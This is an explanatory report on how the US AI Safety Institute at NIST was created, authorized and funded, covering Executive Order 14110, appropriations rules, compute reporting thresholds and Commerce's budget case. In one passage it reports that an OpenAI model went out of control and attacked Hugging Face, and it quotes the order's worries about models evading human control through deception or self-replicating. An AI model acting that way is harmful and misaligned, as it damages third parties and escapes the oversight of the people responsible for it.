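# How the US AI Safety Institute at NIST was justified and funded

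## What the institute was and how a federal body gets its powers and money

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and writes guidance on how to test them. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change came after President Trump told agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

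The institute runs on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Congress had still not formally authorized the institute. So officials have had to argue for both its existence and its money.

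### NIST and its earlier work on AI

NIST develops reliable ways to measure things and publishes them for companies, buyers and other agencies to use. It does not regulate AI. Its work on AI began before the institute existed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an agency topic page that has since been retitled, lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices.

Congress gave that work a legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. According to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the act added section 278h-1 to Title 15, which covers commerce and trade. Under that section, NIST had to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

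NIST published the result, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could use it to decide who is responsible for the tool, where its mistakes would hurt patients, how to measure those mistakes and what to do about them. The framework is voluntary, so NIST could not require the hospital to use it.

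Advice to measure a model's risks helps only if somebody knows how, and there were few agreed methods for large general-purpose models. NIST (2023) presented the institute as an answer to this problem, with the aim of measurably improving organizations' ability to evaluate AI systems. On this account, the institute extended work NIST was already doing.

### Testing and advice, without licences or fines

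The institute's first list of tasks was broad. Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's notice from the day of the announcement, mentions standards for safety testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, work against algorithmic discrimination, and privacy. NIST also invited outside organizations into a consortium, whose members would sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers. This arrangement was practical because the institute did not yet have its own appropriation.

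The current list of duties is narrower and more focused on national security. NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, helping industry write voluntary standards, and checking foreign systems for backdoors. It lists no power to license a model, block its release or fine its maker. The institute depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. By June 2026 it had new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

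The Associated Press compares this with car safety. Researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data, and prescribe national standards that manufacturers must meet. The institute can run similar tests on an AI model if the developer provides access, but it cannot set standards that developers must meet.

### The ordinary route to powers and money

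A federal body normally needs two kinds of law. An authorization creates the body, sets its duties and often names a spending level, but supplies no money. An appropriation supplies the money for a fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes these as two steps in a sequence set by House and Senate rules. The Constitution requires only an appropriation made by law before money leaves the Treasury.

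Saturno and Lynch (2023), in *The Appropriations Process*, follow the money through a normal year:

1. The President sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February. Agencies follow with detailed justifications of what they plan to spend and what they did with last year's money.
2. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber study the requests, usually hold hearings, and draft one bill apiece. NIST's money is in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill.
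3. The full Appropriations Committees amend and approve the bills, usually with written reports that tell agencies how to use the funds.
4. The two chambers settle their differences and pass a final text, which the President signs.
5. The agency spends. It generally may not spend more than the law provides, or less, or for another purpose.

A department's funding can change considerably between the President's request and the final law, as the Commerce Department's did in fiscal 2025. The Biden administration asked for $11.465 billion. The House committee reported a bill on 9 July 2024 with $9.848 billion, and the Senate committee's bill had $11.545 billion. Congress enacted neither bill and instead passed a full-year stopgap that gave Commerce $10.388 billion, $440 million less than in fiscal 2024. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations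 for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025).

The institute doesn't show up in totals like these because appropriations acts mostly give a lump sum to each large account, and a $10 million office is a very small part of one. Readers usually have to look for it in the texts that accompany the bill.

### An order and an announcement first

The institute followed this route more or less in reverse. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST a set of AI tasks, on 30 October 2023. The institute was announced two days later, and NIST described it as part of its response to the order. At that point, Congress had neither authorized the institute nor appropriated money for it. Fiscal 2024 was already a month old, and the budget request for that year had gone to Congress months before, so the fiscal 2025 request was the first that could treat the institute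 as an existing office.

All of this was legal and not very unusual, because a president can direct how agencies use powers they already have, and NIST had a statutory job in AI. But a president's order cannot create money. The Purpose Statute, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, lets an agency use an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it. NIST could therefore start work that fitted within its existing funds and duties, but had to ask Congress for anything more. Congress can also fund a programme that it has never authorized. Both chambers require their appropriations committees to list such items, which suggests that they are not rare.

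Because the institute was created without an authorizing statute, very little about it is fixed. A later president can revoke an order, as President Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Secretary can rename the institute and rewrite its mission. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A statute could settle who runs the office and whom its staff answer to. Members of both chambers have proposed one. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* covers a Senate bill of February 2026, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a House bill that cleared committee that June.

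### "No less than", "up to", and the stopgap year

When the House and Senate agree on a final appropriations bill, their negotiators also write an explanatory statement. This statement can be the only place where Congress mentions a small office by name, so the exact wording matters.

If the law gives a NIST account $1 billion, the statement might add a line about how much of it should go to the institute. With the words "no less than $10 million", Congress sets a floor, so NIST should spend at least that much on the institute and may spend more. "Up to $10 million" is a ceiling, which NIST can follow by spending $10 million, $3 million, or nothing at all. Either line could appear in a press release as "$10 million for AI safety". Neither adds money to the account, so whatever NIST spends on the institute leaves less for its other work.

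The phrase's legal force depends on where it appears. If Congress writes a cap into the appropriations act itself, an official who exceeds it breaks the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending beyond what Congress has allowed. A cap in an explanatory statement is weaker because such statements do not go through the constitutional steps for making law and so do not bind agencies as a statute does (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). Congress can make the language binding by incorporating it into the act by reference. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a manual from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also treats the two separately, with one section on earmarks and another on restrictions that appear in legislative history.

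Agencies mostly comply anyway. Aherne quotes the political scientist Richard Fenno, who observed in 1966 that Congress expected agencies to take committee reports almost as seriously as law. Agencies have an incentive to do so, since one that ignores this year's report must ask the same subcommittee for money next year.

If Congress has not finished its spending bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which extends earlier funding for some weeks or months, or for the whole year, usually at the previous year's level. An established programme can keep operating at that level. A new one may have no earlier funding to extend, and these resolutions usually include a clause forbidding agencies to start activities that were not funded the year before. A programme in its second year is slightly better off, but it gets another start-up budget when it had planned to grow.

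The 2025 continuing resolution held most CJS accounts at their 2024 level. The freeze applies to whole accounts, so an agency can sometimes shift money within one, subject to limits set by Congress. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the institute's funding at $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. This flat funding is hard to interpret as Congress's judgment of the institute, since a continuing resolution keeps funding level whether or not anyone in Congress has looked at the evidence.

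### Observed harm, anticipated harm, and the case in between

The evidence for the institute is easier to judge once harm that has happened is kept apart from harm that people expect.

Observed harm is documented damage that AI has already caused. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the attack at a House hearing that same week as a reason to support the institute. The attack counts as observed harm because it had a real victim and a public account. It can support a bigger budget in 2026, but it cannot have been a reason for founding the institute in 2023.

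Anticipated harm is damage that has not yet happened but that people infer from tests, trends, theory or expert judgment. A standard example is a future model that gives a small group enough help to make a biological weapon. The example comes up often because the possible loss is enormous. But the argument for it depends on the model knowing enough, the group being able to carry out the laboratory work, and nobody stopping them, and a sceptic can doubt any of these steps.

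Much of what a testing office produces falls between observed and anticipated harm. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a copy of a company's network in a sealed laboratory, and the model finds a flaw and breaks in. The evaluator has observed that the model can do this, but nobody has suffered any damage, and whether anyone will use the ability against a real company is still a forecast. Strictly speaking, this is anticipated harm, but it is much better supported than a forecast from theory alone because another tester can rerun the experiment and check the result.

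NIST says the institute will now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In all of these fields, a tester can demonstrate a capability that has not harmed anyone, so "demonstrable" cannot mean "observed" here. Readers who take it that way will think the institute's case rests on more past damage than it does.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
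|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the institute |
| 9 July 2024 | The House Appropriations Committee reports its fiscal 2025 CJS bill |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute CAISI |
| 26 February 2026 | Four senators introduce the Future of AI Innovation Act |
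| 25 June 2026 | The House Science Committee advances Obernolte's bill on CAISI |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to use the term "super intelligence" |
| 12 October 2026 | The Information reports the plan to move three officials to the White House |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that the institute has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research |

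## The case made in Executive Order 14110

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages. Most cover subjects such as visas, hiring, housing, health care and the government's own use of AI. Only a few concern NIST, and the reasons for NIST's tasks are spread over the first four sections.

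### From purpose to duties

Section 1 opens with the claim that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". President Biden warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition, and endanger national security. He then argued that the country could get the benefits only by reducing these risks, and that the speed of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead". The claim about speed is the reason for acting before anybody knew more, but the order has no figures to support it.

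Section 2 turns this into eight principles, covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The safety principle comes closest to a case for a testing office. It calls for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" and for ways to test systems before anyone uses them, while allowing for AI's "opacity and complexity". The reasoning seems to be that nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its design, so someone has to test it, and that the results are hard to compare unless testers share a method.

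Section 3 defines the models that most worried the drafters, dual-use foundation models. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting parts of the data and doesn't need people to label it first. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, and works in many contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards and has never caused harm.

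Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce the following:

- a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content
- a companion to its framework for secure software development
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity
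- guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or behave harmfully
- environments for testing AI, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidelines, the reported results were to follow them. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary, but this requirement would have made some of it the basis for a compulsory report.

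### The harms and their verbs

Biden named both observed and anticipated harms, and the verbs mostly show which is which.

| Harm | Wording in the order | Section | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AI systems "have reproduced and intensified existing inequities" | 2(d) | Observed |
| Fraud | Irresponsible use "could exacerbate" it | 1 | Mostly anticipated |
| Job loss | "possible future AI-related disruptions" | 6(a) | Anticipated |
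| Cyberattack | Capabilities that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" | 4.2(c) | Anticipated |
| Biological weapons | A risk from synthetic genetic material that "could be substantially increased" by AI | 4.4(b) | Anticipated |
| Loss of human control | Models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" | 3(k) | Anticipated |

Discrimination is the only one of the six that the order plainly describes as having already happened. In the same passage, Biden wrote that "we have seen what happens" when AI deepens bias in hiring, housing and health care. Fraud is less clear. Section 1 uses "could", but section 8 refers to unwanted robocalls that AI already makes easier or worse, so the drafters evidently thought some AI-assisted fraud was already happening. Cyberattacks had also done plenty of damage by 2023, and section 4.2 relies on a national emergency declared over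 them in 2015, but the drafters expected AI models to add to that damage.

Privacy falls somewhere in between, because the order describes a capability that exists and a harm that may follow, as with the evaluator's break-in to a laboratory copy of a network. According to section 2(f), AI "is making it easier" to extract and link sensitive information about people, which "can increase the risk" that somebody exploits it.

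The division matters for the institute because Biden gave most of the work on discrimination to other officials, including the Attorney General, the Secretary of Labor and the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development. NIST's work on evaluating capabilities focused on fields like cybersecurity and biosecurity, where the order describes harms that could happen. The split isn't complete, since the order's definition of red-teaming also covers discriminatory outputs. But defending the institute by citing biased hiring software would mean using the order's best-established harm to justify work that was mostly about other risks.

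### Evidence to be gathered later

The order cites no study, test result or incident as proof that any of these harms had happened or would happen. It refers to statutes, earlier orders and government frameworks. An executive order is a set of instructions to officials, so it doesn't need to prove its premises the way a scientific paper does. But the order doesn't indicate how likely an AI-assisted biological attack was in 2023.

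Biden's order required agencies to gather a lot of evidence about AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and had to consult outside model evaluators where appropriate. The Defense Secretary had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. The Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labor market. Regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess AI's risks within 90 days and then every year. In health care, officials had to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, which could eventually provide evidence of observed harm.

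Companies had to start reporting after 90 days, but the Homeland Security evaluation wasn't due until 180 days and NIST's guidance on how to run the tests until 270. In the meantime, developers had to report any tests they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This order is odd if one expects evidence to come before action, though it could reasonably be defended on the grounds that the reports were a way to gather evidence, since the companies knew things about their models that the government didn't.

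A more basic objection was that the tests might not measure much. In February 2024, *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order*, from the research institute Data & Society, repeated a complaint from the House Science Committee that AI safety methods, and many claims about AI itself, are contested and lack scientific validity. Data & Society concluded from this that NIST had an important job to do in building sound methods. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on the tests as they were in 2024, but also a reason to fund work on improving them. It doesn't show that the anticipated harms are likely, and better tests might have shown that some of them aren't.

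### Why the order counted operations

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain until its developer has trained and tested it. Commerce needed to know before then which companies had to report, so the order used a quantity that a company can calculate in advance, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, were connected at over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training.

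The order includes no explanation of these numbers. They are presumably based on the idea that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and so can do more damage. The lower threshold for biology makes sense if a specialised model can become dangerous with far less training. But it fits badly with the definition in section 3, because a model trained mostly on gene sequences has hardly learned from "broad data".

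Suppose a company owns a cluster exactly at the reporting line, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Training doesn't reach that maximum, so assume the cluster averages 40 percent of it, or 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

| Length of training run | Seconds | Total operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 2,419,200 | 9.68 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
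| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

If the company stops training after 28 days, the interim rule does not require it to report anything about the model. If it plans to train for 30 days, it must report the plan, its security measures and its red-team results. The longer run uses about 7 percent more computation, and two extra days are unlikely to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. The company has to report the cluster either way. If it used the same cluster to train a biological model, it would cross the lower threshold in about 42 minutes.

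Any numerical threshold, such as a speed limit, has this problem near the cutoff. It would be worse if the threshold also sorted models badly far from the cutoff. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. A developer who found a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model with far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

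The administration's partial answer was that the order told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly and didn't limit them to counting operations. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule and said that Commerce expected to update the conditions as the technology advanced (Federal Register, 2024). Updates would help with an outdated threshold, but they would help less with a model whose danger had little to do with its size, unless Commerce found something better to measure.

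### The Defense Production Act

Biden needed legal authority to make private companies hand over their test results, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the president direct industry for national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose details of training, cybersecurity and safety tests for their large future models. The Department of Commerce said the reporting measures built on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House earlier that year.

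The order's use of the Defense Production Act became its most disputed part. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said "There's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, an opinion piece in The Hill, argued similarly that Congress meant the act to prevent shortages during wars and emergencies, and that Biden was stretching a rarely used and coercive part of it to regulate an industry without Congress. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, called this use of the act "quite frankly illegal" and complained that the new powers had no natural end date, according to The Washington Times (2024).

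The information-gathering provision that the bureau relied on doesn't mention an emergency, which weakens the objection about emergencies. It lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Defense Production Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Biden did rely on a declared emergency in section 4.2, but for a separate duty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The Defense Production Act itself lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has extended it many times, most recently through September 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

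A better objection is that the order used the Defense Production Act for something outside its purpose. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that the act's text and its definition of "national defense" give it a narrow scope. It also argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible crises of supply and production. There was no shortage of chatbots in 2023. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* added that compulsory disclosure violated developers' privacy and property rights.

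The bureau gave its fullest reply in the proposed rule. It argued that manufacturers already put AI into military aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software, that dual-use foundation models could improve these products, and that foreign governments were working on the same thing. To keep the defense industry competitive, it said, the government had to know how many American companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well the companies protected them from hackers. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. On privacy, the bureau promised to keep the companies' answers confidential.

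This justification works fairly well for counting companies and clusters, which is much like an ordinary industry study. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model can copy itself. The bureau argued that the government might need to invest in the defense industry to counter dangerous capabilities. That could be true, but the same reasoning would cover almost any dangerous product. Companies would also have had to file every quarter, and one that no longer met the conditions would have had to continue until it had filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

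Later legal developments would probably have helped the critics. NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, points out that the act uses the kind of broad wording that the Supreme Court has recently found unclear under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides something of vast importance. The Court had also limited President Truman's power during the Korean War by ruling against his seizure of the steel mills.

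The dispute didn't really concern NIST's own work. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and one of the order's sharper critics, conceded in *Chilson Testimony* (2024) that many of the order's actions were legal because they only gathered information or urged agencies to use powers they already had. NIST's guidelines seem to fit this description easily. Section 4.1 doesn't rely on the Defense Production Act, and NIST could have written every document listed there even if nobody had filed a report under section 4.2.

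The bureau collected some information through a compulsory survey, which it sent to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The public rulemaking record from Biden's final year does not show that regular quarterly reports ever began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule requiring them as a proposal in a copy from November 2024.

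### Whether the order created the institute

The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute, though it provides for other new bodies. It establishes a White House AI Council and lists its members in 29 entries. It also tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services to create an AI task force. For NIST, the closest it comes is an instruction to launch "an initiative" on guidance and benchmarks.

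People close to the events nevertheless described the institute's origin in several ways:

| Source | Date | Account of the institute's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's launch release | 1 November 2023 | "At the Direction of President Biden" |
| Vice President Harris | 1 November 2023 | "President Biden and I have established" it |
| NIST | 2 November 2023 | "part of NIST's response" to the order |
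| House Science Committee members | December 2023 | "established in" the order |
| Commerce, a year after the order | 2024 | "the Department has established" it |

The committee members' version misreads the order. It appears in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office about a letter that the committee's leaders from both parties had sent to NIST. Akin made much the same mistake on the day of the launch, when it counted the institute among the responsibilities listed in the order. Section 4.1 directs NIST to produce guidelines, benchmarks and test environments, all of which NIST could have assigned to its existing staff.

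The Department of Commerce (2023) worded its launch release more carefully, crediting Biden's direction but writing that the institute would "support the responsibilities assigned" to the department by the order. Those statements are consistent if Biden, or someone speaking for him, told Commerce to set up an office to do the order's work. *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, a notice from another law firm, Husch Blackwell, gives this interpretation and describes a direction that came two days after the order. However, the launch release doesn't cite any written instruction besides the order, and the department's 30 October release about the order didn't mention an institute. MeriTalk reported that Harris credited the White House in her London speech, while the Department of Commerce later took the credit for itself.

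The best-supported account is that the Commerce Department created the institute inside NIST, at the President's request, to carry out tasks in the order. That description obscures a change in NIST's job. Section 4.1 directs NIST to write guidance so that developers can test their models, and it leaves the tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats to the Energy Department. Commerce announced an institute that would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". NIST could evaluate models with the agreement of the companies involved, but the order hadn't directed it to do so.

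### No money and no permanence

Section 13(b) makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so officials had to start with the money they had. The only dollar figure in the order's 36 pages is up to $2 million in prize money, from an existing fund, for organizations that help small businesses. The order required NIST to deliver five major products within 270 days but included no budget line for any of them.

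By 22 February 2024, 115 of those days had passed. That day, members of both parties asked House appropriators for an extra $10 million "to establish" an institute that Commerce had announced almost four months earlier, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office.

The order also could not protect the work from a change of president. Section 13(c) creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company or citizen could not sue to keep the tests going. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a new order (Federal Register, 2025), he then told his advisers to review all actions that agencies had taken under the old one. The revocation didn't close the institute, because the revoked order hadn't created it. But Commerce had justified the institute as support for that order, and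 now needed another reason to keep it.

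## The Commerce Department's case and its budget request

The executive order gave NIST a list of tasks, but the Commerce Department still had to explain why the work needed a new institute and why Congress should pay for it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, made most of this case between November 2023 and July 2024. They often mentioned danger, but they mostly argued that nobody could yet measure the safety of advanced AI properly and that Americans would get more out of AI if they trusted it.

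### From Bletchley Park to the consortium

Raimondo announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park in England. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, called its subject "one of the most important challenges facing us all". Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters that the institute would evaluate "known and emerging risks" of frontier models, which are the most advanced models. A known risk need not be an observed harm, and the same is true of "demonstrable risks", a phrase NIST used later.

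Raimondo also asked companies for help, telling the audience, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." She promised a formal partnership with Britain's AI safety institute. The two governments signed the partnership agreement in 2024, and she described it in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* as the culmination of her promise at Bletchley.

The statements in Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) are more about NIST's abilities than AI's dangers. Raimondo cited the agency's "long history of developing standards". Locascio promised guidelines, tools and test environments for "AI safety and trust". Neither mentioned an accident or attack that the institute might have prevented.

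In February 2024 Raimondo chose the institute's first leaders. The director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* includes statements from seven officials. Four mentioned the order, and none named a particular harm. Tabassi came closest to giving a reason for the institute, arguing that the country needed a firm understanding of AI's capabilities and limitations. Kelly's first priority was to carry out the order's tasks, though she also hoped to make the institute "a long-term asset".

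The same month, Raimondo launched the institute's consortium, whose more than 200 members included AI developers, large companies, start-ups, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. The members would help with guidelines for red-teaming, tests of what models can do, risk management, and watermarks for AI-generated content. Raimondo said Biden had given her department two goals, to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem".

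According to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, the consortium's members made up the largest collection of AI testing teams so far. Their task was to lay the foundations of "a new measurement science in AI safety".

Some of the members were companies whose models the institute hoped to test, and they would help write the tests. NIST usually writes standards with the industries that use them, and AI developers know more about their models than anyone else. But a company has an interest in tests that its own model will pass. The universities and civil society groups among the members might reduce this problem if they have enough staff to keep up with the companies.

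### The strategic vision as an argument

On 21 May 2024, as another AI summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its two principles, "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Raimondo added that "Safety fosters innovation". The next day, Locascio made the economic case to the House Science Committee in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*: "If new technologies are not trusted, they are not adopted." She added that a country that doesn't adopt them loses its lead in the technology and the benefits to its economy and security.

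Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI could bring great benefits, but there are "very real dangers" if companies develop or use it irresponsibly.
2. The country will get the benefits only if people trust AI enough to adopt it, and they will trust it more if it is safe.
3. Making AI safe requires a science of how to test models and reduce their risks.
4. This science is immature. The most advanced models have no standardized metrics, and methods for testing and validation are underdeveloped.
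5. NIST is well placed to build the science, because it has long experience with measurement and can bring companies, researchers and foreign governments together.

The conclusion is that the government should build the science, and that the institute is the place to do it.

Only the claim about dangers depends on harm. That harm is anticipated, because although Raimondo used the present tense, she said the dangers exist "if" AI "is not developed and deployed responsibly". Her department's announcement includes no example of the dangers or estimate of their likelihood.

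The claim about trust is economic. It is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which may have to answer for a tool's mistakes and would want to see test results before buying it. It is less plausible for the general public, since millions of people were already using chatbots in 2024 without waiting for a federal test. People can also trust an unsafe system, so an increase in AI's popularity because of the institute would not by itself show that the institute had made AI safer.

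The department's best-supported premise is that the science is immature. Defending it required no predictions, because anyone could check whether standard tests for frontier models existed. But a lack of tests justifies public spending only if AI is dangerous or if better tests would bring large benefits, and Commerce offered the least evidence for those two claims.

Commerce also left unstated most of the case for a government role, given that AI companies can test their own models and some do. One argument is that a public body has less reason to choose flattering tests, and that buyers can compare two models only if both companies use the same method. Governments standardized weights and measures for much the same reason, and NIST's submission to Congress discusses that history at some length. This is a good argument for shared tests, but it doesn't establish how much they should cost.

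### What NIST asked Congress for

The administration sent Congress its fiscal 2025 budget on 11 March 2024. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million for AI on top of a base of $35 million, for a total of $82.7 million. The number of AI positions would rise from 28 to 72. The AI increase was the largest requested for NIST's research programmes, followed by $13.9 million for quantum science.

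The 44 new positions were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, four program managers and four administrative or technical staff. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 33 full-time staff in the first year. The list has no biologists or chemists, so the institute would have needed expertise from NIST's other laboratories, contractors or other agencies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

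Most of the money was for things other than staff. The amounts below are rounded:

| Use of the extra $47.7 million | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and similar contributions | $14.0 million | 29% |
| Research and development contracts | $13.5 million | 28% |
| Pay and benefits | $5.7 million | 12% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $5.1 million | 11% |
| Other services from outside the government | $3.8 million | 8% |
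| Equipment | $2.8 million | 6% |
| Everything else | $2.9 million | 6% |

Grants and research contracts would take up 57 percent of the increase. NIST would use this money to pay others to do research, whereas consortium members contribute their own people and equipment.

NIST described two efforts. The first was the institute, which would create guidelines, benchmarks and metrics, evaluate dangerous capabilities, and run competitions and joint research to improve red-teaming and watermarking. The second was a wider programme of AI research and standards, including starting to build testing infrastructure, writing guidance on transparency and helping organizations use the AI Risk Management Framework.

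NIST based its case almost entirely on missing science. It said AI lacked an "adequate scientific underpinning and practical tools", as well as the standards and test methods needed to evaluate systems for "safety, security, and bias". With the money, it would "begin to address this gap". The justification includes no incidents, damage estimates or forecasts of what might happen if Congress refused.

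Elsewhere in the submission, NIST lists the institute among its efforts on the "potential discriminatory effects" of AI. The word "potential" is oddly weak, since the executive order had described discrimination as already happening. The entry describes the institute's mission as building the science for safe and trustworthy AI, but doesn't explain what the institute would do about discrimination.

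NIST offered Congress one measure of the results, which was the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on new AI testbeds. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and a testbed is a controlled environment for running tests.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

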